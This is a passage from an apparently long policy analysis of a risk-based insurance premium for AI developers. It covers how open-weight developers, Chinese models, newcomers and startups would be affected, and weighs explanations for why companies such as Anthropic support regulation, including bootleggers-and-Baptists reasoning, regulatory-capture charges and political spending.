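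A premium couldn't easily include the same concessions. If the government ignored harm from altered copies and from copies the developer no longer held, it would leave out the main reasons that publishing a model raises its risk.

### Where the critics stand in 2026

Meta has less at stake than it did in 2024, because it no longer publishes the weights of its strongest models. That year, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). But Meta kept the weights private when it launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026, a break from its practice with Llama (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026).

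In August, Meta published a family of small models called Muse Glimmer. It also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). By September it had released Muse Spark 1.3 and wouldn't say whether it would publish that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

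On October 12, Meta introduced two models that it calls its most capable (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) and sold access to Muse Wonder through its own service. Three days later it published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training.

A company that publishes only its second-best models could keep its premium down by waiting until others had released stronger ones. Meta would probably still object to an assessment that delayed its releases. Zuckerberg warned in his essay that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He accepted some oversight, however, and proposed that developers give the government early versions of their models during training. Meta's board will also approve the safety criteria for its releases and check that each release meets them. Meta might therefore ask an assessor to give it credit for its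 own controls.

Most of the organizations that criticized SB 1047 have since signed the open letter on Nvidia's website, including Meta, a16z, Y Combinator, Hugging Face and Mozilla. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to counter any government move to ban or limit open-weight models.

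The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms," though they don't mention insurance. Zuckerberg takes a similar view of biological risks, writing that companies should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. A risk-based premium charges for disasters that haven't happened, so a company that thinks regulation should wait for evidence of harm might object even if the assessor were perfectly fair.

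Axios found that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run more models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and free alternatives could force them to lower their prices. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, the conservative commentator Dmitri Bolt (2026) accuses large AI companies of using federal regulation to limit open-source competitors.

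That accusation fits Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's or Google's. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but OpenAI and Google did, even though they mostly sell closed models. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, so it doesn't show that they would oppose a higher premium for publishing weights. But it suggests that we can't assume every closed developer would campaign for one.

Open-source groups would probably ask for a charge based on how much a developer can control. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that legal duties should follow a company's actual knowledge and control. His example is a California law requiring operating systems to collect users' ages. Volunteers who maintain free operating systems might have no user accounts through which to collect ages, so lawmakers exempted software that anyone may copy, redistribute and modify.

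The principle works less well for a premium. A developer loses control of copies by choosing to publish them, so if it paid only for the copies it controlled, it could lower its bill by publishing.

### Chinese models outside an American scheme

In 2024, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year, The Markup reported. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese models took the lead anyway. Before the releases of Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one. SB 1047 can't have caused this, but a large premium could still widen the gap if it applied only to American developers.

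The US government could require a premium from any company with offices or sales in the United States. It would have more trouble collecting from a Chinese developer that has neither and puts its weights online. American businesses could still download the model or pay an American cloud company to run it.

Free foreign models would also limit how much a safer American developer could gain from its rivals' premiums. In Salop and Scheffman's simplified equation, the price increase depended on the rise in rivals' marginal cost (ΔMC) and on how strongly rivals' supply (s) and customers' demand (d) responded to the price. If companies outside the scheme supply e more units for each $1 increase, the equation becomes

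Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d + e)

In the earlier example, s and d were both 1, and a $10 increase in rivals' costs raised the price by $5. Suppose that cloud companies running Chinese models would supply three more units for every $1 the price rises. The price would then rise by only $2, so a developer whose own premium was $3 a unit would lose money from the charges instead of gaining. Chinese models would have less effect if customers thought them clearly worse or didn't trust them.

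The scheme's designers would also have to decide whether it pays for damage that an uninsured Chinese model causes in the United States. Suppose such damage averages $300 million a year, and American developers' own models cause another $600 million. If premiums covered all $900 million, American developers would pay 50% more than the cost of their own risks. A careful developer could then oppose the scheme even if the government rated its risk fairly.

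A developer that hoped to profit from the premium would therefore have reason to ask for restrictions on foreign models as well. Meta competes with those models, but Zuckerberg opposes restricting them because he thinks it would leave Americans with worse and more centralized AI. The administration seems divided. According to Axios, officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, while David Sacks has publicly championed open weights.

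### Newcomers without a track record

An assessor who knows nothing about a newcomer has to treat it as an average company. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 1% chance of a serious incident each year, and half are careless, with a 20% chance. If each incident costs the scheme an average of $2 billion, a careful developer should pay $20 million a year and a careless one $400 million. A newcomer could be either, so it would pay the average, $210 million.

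A careful company has a 95% chance of going five years without an incident, compared with 33% for a careless one. The assessor can therefore be 74% sure that an established developer with that record is careful, and the developer's premium falls to about $117 million. A careful newcomer would pay $93 million a year more than the established developer, although the two are equally safe.

By the same reasoning, established developers deserve much less credit for avoiding catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is 0.1% for a careful company and 0.5% for a careless one, almost every company will go five years without one. A clean record over that period would lower the premium only from $300 million to $298 million. Newcomers could fairly object to a large discount for avoiding catastrophes so far. A discount based on smaller incidents would be easier to defend, but only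 if those incidents help predict catastrophes.

Newcomers could instead try to prove that they are safe. If the necessary tests, audits and staff cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 10% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

A newcomer also has less time to spread the cost of building a safety program. If the program costs $200 million, an established developer that has used it for ten years has paid an average of $20 million a year. A newcomer whose investors will judge it after two years has to spend $100 million a year, probably while it is losing money. The newcomer can still avoid the cost by not entering the market, but the established developer has already spent the money, so the cost no longer affects whether it stays.

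Some newcomers, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, could afford a premium large enough to deter a smaller company. Musk supported SB 1047, but xAI received an F in the latest AI Safety Index, which suggests that its current practices might raise its premium more than being new would. SpaceX also signed the letter supporting open weights.

Reflection would have a harder time. It announced its first model only in October 2026, and it plans to publish the weights. An assessor could therefore charge it more both for its short record and for its openness. Other young laboratories, such as Periodic Labs and humans&, also signed the letter. Their signatures show support for open weights, but not how they would view a premium on closed models.

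A late entrant can score well. Anthropic started in 2021, more than a decade after DeepMind, and now ranks above Google DeepMind in the Index. A new company founded by experienced safety researchers might welcome a rating scheme that let it prove itself quickly, but it would have much less reason to welcome one that counted years in business.

### Startups below the threshold

A premium could still affect startups too small to owe it, depending on what they sell. In the earlier example with two developers, premiums averaging $12 a unit raised the price of AI services by 15%. A startup that spends $2 million a year on those services would pay $300,000 more for the same use. A startup that sells its own small model could instead raise its price a little, or attract customers leaving the larger developers.

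Startups that build on open models might have more to lose, so they could object to the charge even though they would never pay it themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that these models let small businesses compete with larger ones. If a premium stopped American developers from publishing strong models, a startup might have to pay for a closed model or use a Chinese one.

A startup that expects to grow would also consider the cost of crossing the threshold. If coverage began at $500 million in revenue and the smallest premium were $50 million, growing from $499 million to $501 million would bring in $2 million more revenue but cost at least $50 million in premiums. The government might also change the threshold later. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, complained to Goldman about this uncertainty in SB 1047: "They could move the threshold up or down."

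### What might win them over

The government could reduce opposition by making the scheme easier on newcomers and open-weight developers, but most ways of doing this would also make premiums a less accurate measure of risk.

| Remedy | Who would probably welcome it | What it would cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional rating, with a refund for good results | Careful newcomers with enough cash | Little, if the newcomer pays the full average rate first |
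| Lower starting rate for newcomers | All newcomers | Careless newcomers underpay |
| Discount for safeguards that survive tampering | Open-weight developers that invest in safety | Depends on how well the tests imitate real attackers |
| Charge only for added risk | Open-weight developers that publish after others | Nobody pays for much of the shared risk |
| Charge companies that run open models for customers | Open-weight developers, but not cloud companies | Misses copies that people run themselves |
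| Exempt small companies | Startups | Misses small companies with dangerous models |
| Exempt all open weights | Open-weight developers | Misses what may be the largest risks |

A refund would probably preserve accuracy best. In the earlier example, a newcomer could pay the average premium of $210 million a year and get part of it back from the government as evidence of its care accumulated. A careful newcomer might prefer this to a permanent surcharge, but it would still have to find the money when it could least afford to. If the government started newcomers at the established developer's rate of $117 million instead, the scheme would lose an average of $93 million a year on each one. It couldn't recover that money from a careless newcomer that went bankrupt.

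The government could also learn about newcomers faster. A company that let evaluators work inside its offices, or released its model to a few customers first, could get a more accurate rating in months instead of years. This would suit a careful newcomer without requiring a subsidy, though a careless one would probably still prefer the lower starting rate.

The government could charge the cloud companies that run open-weight models. Meta's announcement lists seven services that offer Muse Spark Open, including Together AI and Groq. These services have paying customers, so they could pass on a charge per use. The same rule could cover Chinese models running on American servers. But an attacker could avoid the charge and the monitoring by running the model privately.

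Exempting all open weights would win the most support from the companies that publish them, but it would give developers a financial reason to publish models that are safer kept private. In this section's first example, the developer owed a $100 million premium while its model was private. Under the exemption, publishing the model would save the developer that money and raise society's expected losses to $1 billion.

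An exemption for small open models would be safer. According to Constantin, the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models unless they are frontier models. With a small-model exemption, developers might pay nothing for models like Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. But Meta trained Glimmer through *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one. A threshold based only on the computing power used for the small model could miss abilities it learned from the larger one. The government would have to test small models for dangerous abilities before exempting them, and a developer that published many of them might object to the cost of the tests.

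Exemptions could also make safer established developers less likely to support the scheme, because they gain less when their rivals don't pay. A leading developer might accept an exemption for startups that don't compete with it, and possibly a refund for newcomers that later prove safe. It would have much more reason to oppose a permanent exemption for Meta or xAI.

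## Competing explanations of a developer's support

A developer may back a costly rule because it wants its rivals to pay more than it does. It could also have other reasons, and most of them would lead it to send lawmakers much the same letter. Its motive would be easier to infer from the details it wanted in the rule, how much it spent to get the rule passed, and what it did if the rule hurt its own business.

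### Five reasons to back a costly rule

A developer that wants to burden its rivals needs them to stay less safe than it is. In the earlier two-developer example, the safer developer's extra profit disappeared once its rival improved enough to pay the same low fee. A developer with this motive would therefore have good reason to keep its safety methods to itself.

Another developer might want to spend on safety without losing business to rivals that don't. Suppose its leaders would give up as much as $500 million a year in profit to make their models safer. The precautions cost $300 million, but a rival that skips them can charge less and take another $400 million of the developer's profit. The leaders won't give up $700 million, so they skip the precautions too. If a law makes the rival take the same precautions, the developer loses only the $300 million, and its leaders go ahead. This developer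 gains when its rivals become safer, so it would gladly share its methods.

A developer might also back a mild rule to make a harsher one less likely. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that Congress will pass a law that would cost it $1 billion a year. If it helps pass a milder law that costs it $300 million a year, the chance that Congress later replaces that law with the harsher one is only 10%. Its expected cost would fall from $500 million to $370 million a year.

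Support for safety rules can also improve a developer's reputation. It may attract staff who worry about AI, reassure cautious customers such as banks, and win goodwill from officials. These benefits depend on people noticing the support, so the developer might publicly endorse a bill while privately asking lawmakers to soften it.

The developer's leaders may also believe the risk is real. They would then accept a rule that cost the company more than it gained, though they might still oppose one they thought wouldn't work or would put a careless competitor ahead.

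A developer with only one of these reasons would probably behave as follows.

| Reason | Thresholds | Strictness | Money spent | If the rule hurt the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden rivals | Low enough to catch every serious competitor | Strict where it already complies | Less than it expects to gain | Opposes the rule |
| Protect its safety spending | Cover anyone who could undercut it | About as strict as its own practices | Up to what undercutting costs it | Accepts the cost if rivals bear it too |
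| Forestall harsher rules | Little preference | Just strict enough to satisfy lawmakers | More when a harsher rule looks likely | Accepts it while the alternative looks worse |
| Reputation | Whatever the public finds reasonable | Sounds strict | Publicly announced gifts | Supports it in public, softens it in private |
| Belief in the risk | Cover any dangerous model, including its own | As strict as the danger requires | Possibly more than it could earn back | Keeps supporting it |

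Few companies have only one reason. A chief executive who fears a catastrophe may employ lobbyists who think mostly about competitors.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays please Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who can sell illegal liquor while the legal shops are shut. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used this example to explain why some companies had been afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules when he was a government economist. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts.

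Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting regulation of this kind needs both groups. The Baptists supply a moral case that politicians can repeat, while the bootleggers supply money. The bootleggers care more about the details. They would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking, which would take away their customers.

One of Yandle's examples is the timber company Weyerhaeuser. To protect the northern spotted owl, it restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. But similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and the price of lumber rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's profit in the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year earlier. The rule cost the company much less than it cost other loggers. Weyerhaeuser also employed biologists to look for owls on other people's land.

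Yandle treats special terms for existing companies as a clue that bootleggers are at work. In an AI insurance scheme, the equivalent might be a discount for years in business. He also asks whether anyone can think of a company that has lobbied for more taxes. A risk-based premium resembles a tax, so by this reasoning even a developer that would gain from one might not ask for it. The community banks that lobbied over deposit insurance in 2010 are only a partial exception, because they wanted to shift an existing charge onto larger banks.

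If the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is applied to AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and a developer with stronger safety practices could be the bootlegger. Anthropic may be both, since its leaders make the moral case themselves. The theory doesn't require bootleggers to be insincere, and it can't show how much of Anthropic's support comes from moral conviction and how much from commercial interest.

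### The accusation of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

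A week later, Amodei (2025) answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

This is a good answer to the claim about startups, although smaller frontier developers still have some duties under the law. But it doesn't address Anthropic's main rivals, because a company that wanted to burden OpenAI and Google would still have good reason to spare the startups that buy its models.

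Critics still focus on small companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that a ten-person startup can't handle the complex rules that Anthropic can, so rules designed for Anthropic's scale are "barriers to entry." But the thresholds Anthropic supports would exempt almost any company that small. The objection is stronger for well-funded late entrants, because Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers that spend over $1 billion a year on research, even if they have no revenue. A company might want that threshold to hold back new competitors, or because it thinks a new model could be dangerous before it earns anything.

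*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker also criticized Anthropic. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. For example, it wanted the government to test the most advanced models more rigorously than others, and to slow the best models without holding back developers that were catching up. Sacks responded that a new regulator would be "a DMV for AI," with long queues of models waiting for approval, a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

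Amodei's point about slowing only the best models could help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival. A rule that delays every developer by three months preserves that lead, while a rule that delays only the most advanced model by three months cuts it to three months. A company trying to burden its rivals should want the rule that delays everyone, but Amodei says Anthropic prefers the other one. That preference would be more convincing if Congress were about to pass such a rule while Anthropic was clearly ahead.

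### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics want stronger regulation. After Anthropic responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode, wrote on October 19, 2026, that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Two days later, Amodei replied to him at length on X.

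*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Four concerned the speed of its work, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Two concerned its safety policies: Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and it had written a second, weaker safety framework. The other three were the draft bill, a letter to Congress that played down hacking incidents involving Anthropic's models, and the comment "you can't do safety from second place."

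Amodei described the first four as ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then gave his own list of nine choices from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost:

- supporting SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was unpopular
- strict safeguards against biological misuse
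- delaying the general release of Mythos
- publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- a dispute with the Department of War
- supporting limits on chip exports
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- publishing detailed reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Some of these choices are better evidence than others. Anthropic loses revenue by refusing Chinese customers, but it also supports export limits that hold back Chinese competitors. The stock gift is expensive but is weak evidence of why a company would support regulation. The delay of Mythos is stronger evidence. Anthropic had the model in February and didn't release it generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The delay gave rivals time to catch up, so it can't have been an attempt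 to burden them. It could still have protected Anthropic's reputation, or spared it lawsuits if criminals had used the model.

Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the items was a scheme, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

Anthropic's weakened promise to stop is the strongest item on Calvin's list. The company loosened the promise and asked for a law that bound everyone, as we would expect if its leaders were afraid that less careful rivals would overtake them. If they cared only about the danger, we might have expected them to keep the promise even when it hurt the business. Their behavior fits the wish to protect safety spending from competition better than the other explanations, though a company that merely found its promise inconvenient might have done the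 same.

Anthropic's record on government power to block models is also mixed. In June 2026, the government temporarily barred foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The following month, Anthropic (2026) still called for governments to have "a way to slow or block" models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that supported such powers only to hurt its rivals would probably have changed its mind by then. But the draft bill that leaked in October set a much higher bar for blocking, which suggests Anthropic's support had limits once its staff had to write the details.

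### The "race to the top"

Amodei told Calvin that many of the choices he disliked followed from a strategy called the *race to the top*. Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible and then uses competition to spread them. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

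Reputation and belief are hard to tell apart as motives here, because Anthropic would be seeking a good reputation partly to make other companies safer. But that strategy conflicts with raising rivals' costs, because it succeeds only when rivals copy Anthropic's practices.

The strategy also gives sincere leaders a reason to protect their company's market position. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to get others to follow its example, although he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this could defend almost any profitable decision as good for safety, including opposition to a rule that hurt Anthropic. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about second place.

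In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his sincerity doesn't help much. Karpf thinks the proposals in Amodei's plan for slowing AI development "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public.

Karpf is especially doubtful about placing outside evaluators in AI companies, which Anthropic had already promised to do. He expects the evaluators to apply for jobs at the company if they earn a fifth of what the employees they work beside earn. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

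This is a strong objection to evaluators without government backing, but it is weaker as evidence of motive. A company that believes in a precaution will often adopt it first and then ask lawmakers to require it, so the law will tend to favor that company whether or not it planned to gain. Slowing only the most advanced models also wouldn't obviously benefit Anthropic.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout suspects AI companies of trying to escape existing law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that they want a special regulator, relief from antitrust law and an override of state laws because new regimes are "far easier to control than old ones." Her argument is a version of the explanation that developers support regulation to forestall harsher rules. It fits the leaked draft's override of state laws, but not Anthropic's June proposal, which would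 leave developers open to lawsuits even if they followed federal rules. OpenAI's support for immunity in Illinois fits her argument better.

### Political spending

AI companies, executives and investors have also donated over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026).

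The two dominant political networks on AI are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports candidates who favor lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First, which wants tighter rules, launched a few months later to counter it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that total.

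| Donor | Network | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First | $40 million, in two gifts |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |

The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, and Leading the Future then became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

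Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its money to influence elections, though a gift for public education can free up other donors' money for campaigns. When it made the first gift, Anthropic (2026) denied that the policies it supported were for its own benefit or meant to hold back smaller developers. Those policies included transparency rules, chip export limits, and opposition to overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. They didn't include public insurance or a risk-based charge.

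The size of the gifts doesn't show whether Anthropic expects to profit. At its third-quarter pace, the company takes in $40 million of revenue in a little over five hours. If a rule raised its profit by $400 million a year, the increase would cover the gifts in about five weeks. But a company with that much revenue could also easily afford the gifts if its motive were fear of a catastrophe. Spending would distinguish the two motives only if a developer spent far more than it could hope to get back.

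Staff opinion matters, as the donations on the other side show. Brockman said he had donated in a personal capacity, and OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it, but some employees still saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. The Brockmans had been expected to give another $25 million in 2026, but in June Brockman told employees that he had no plans to do so and felt terrible about the distraction, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The next month, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

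Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI's top-donating employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. At Anthropic, employees and executives supported the same side. A developer competing to hire people with these views could gain from supporting regulation even if it expected the regulation itself to give it no advantage over its rivals. But Anthropic's leaders may agree with their staff because they hired people who shared their views.

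Wanting a good reputation with officials is a less convincing explanation, at least for 2025. Anthropic supported SB 53 while the White House wanted less state regulation, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, attacked the company for it. Anthropic gave up goodwill with that administration, though it may have hoped to please later ones.

### When self-interest and good policy coincide

A rule that makes a company richer can still be worth having. Kahn compares AI regulation to food safety rules, which big restaurant chains can probably follow more easily than small restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and he argues that the public is better off with the rules.

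Whether a developer supports an AI rule out of greed or sincere belief doesn't change whether the rule is good for society. Suppose a rule prevents $2 billion a year in expected losses, costs $500 million a year to follow, and raises the developer's profit by $100 million a year at its rivals' expense. The rule saves society $1.5 billion a year. If it prevented only $200 million a year in losses, it would cost society $300 million a year.

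A developer's motives matter more when lawmakers can't estimate these numbers themselves and have to rely on its advice. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals could recommend precautions that only it had taken.
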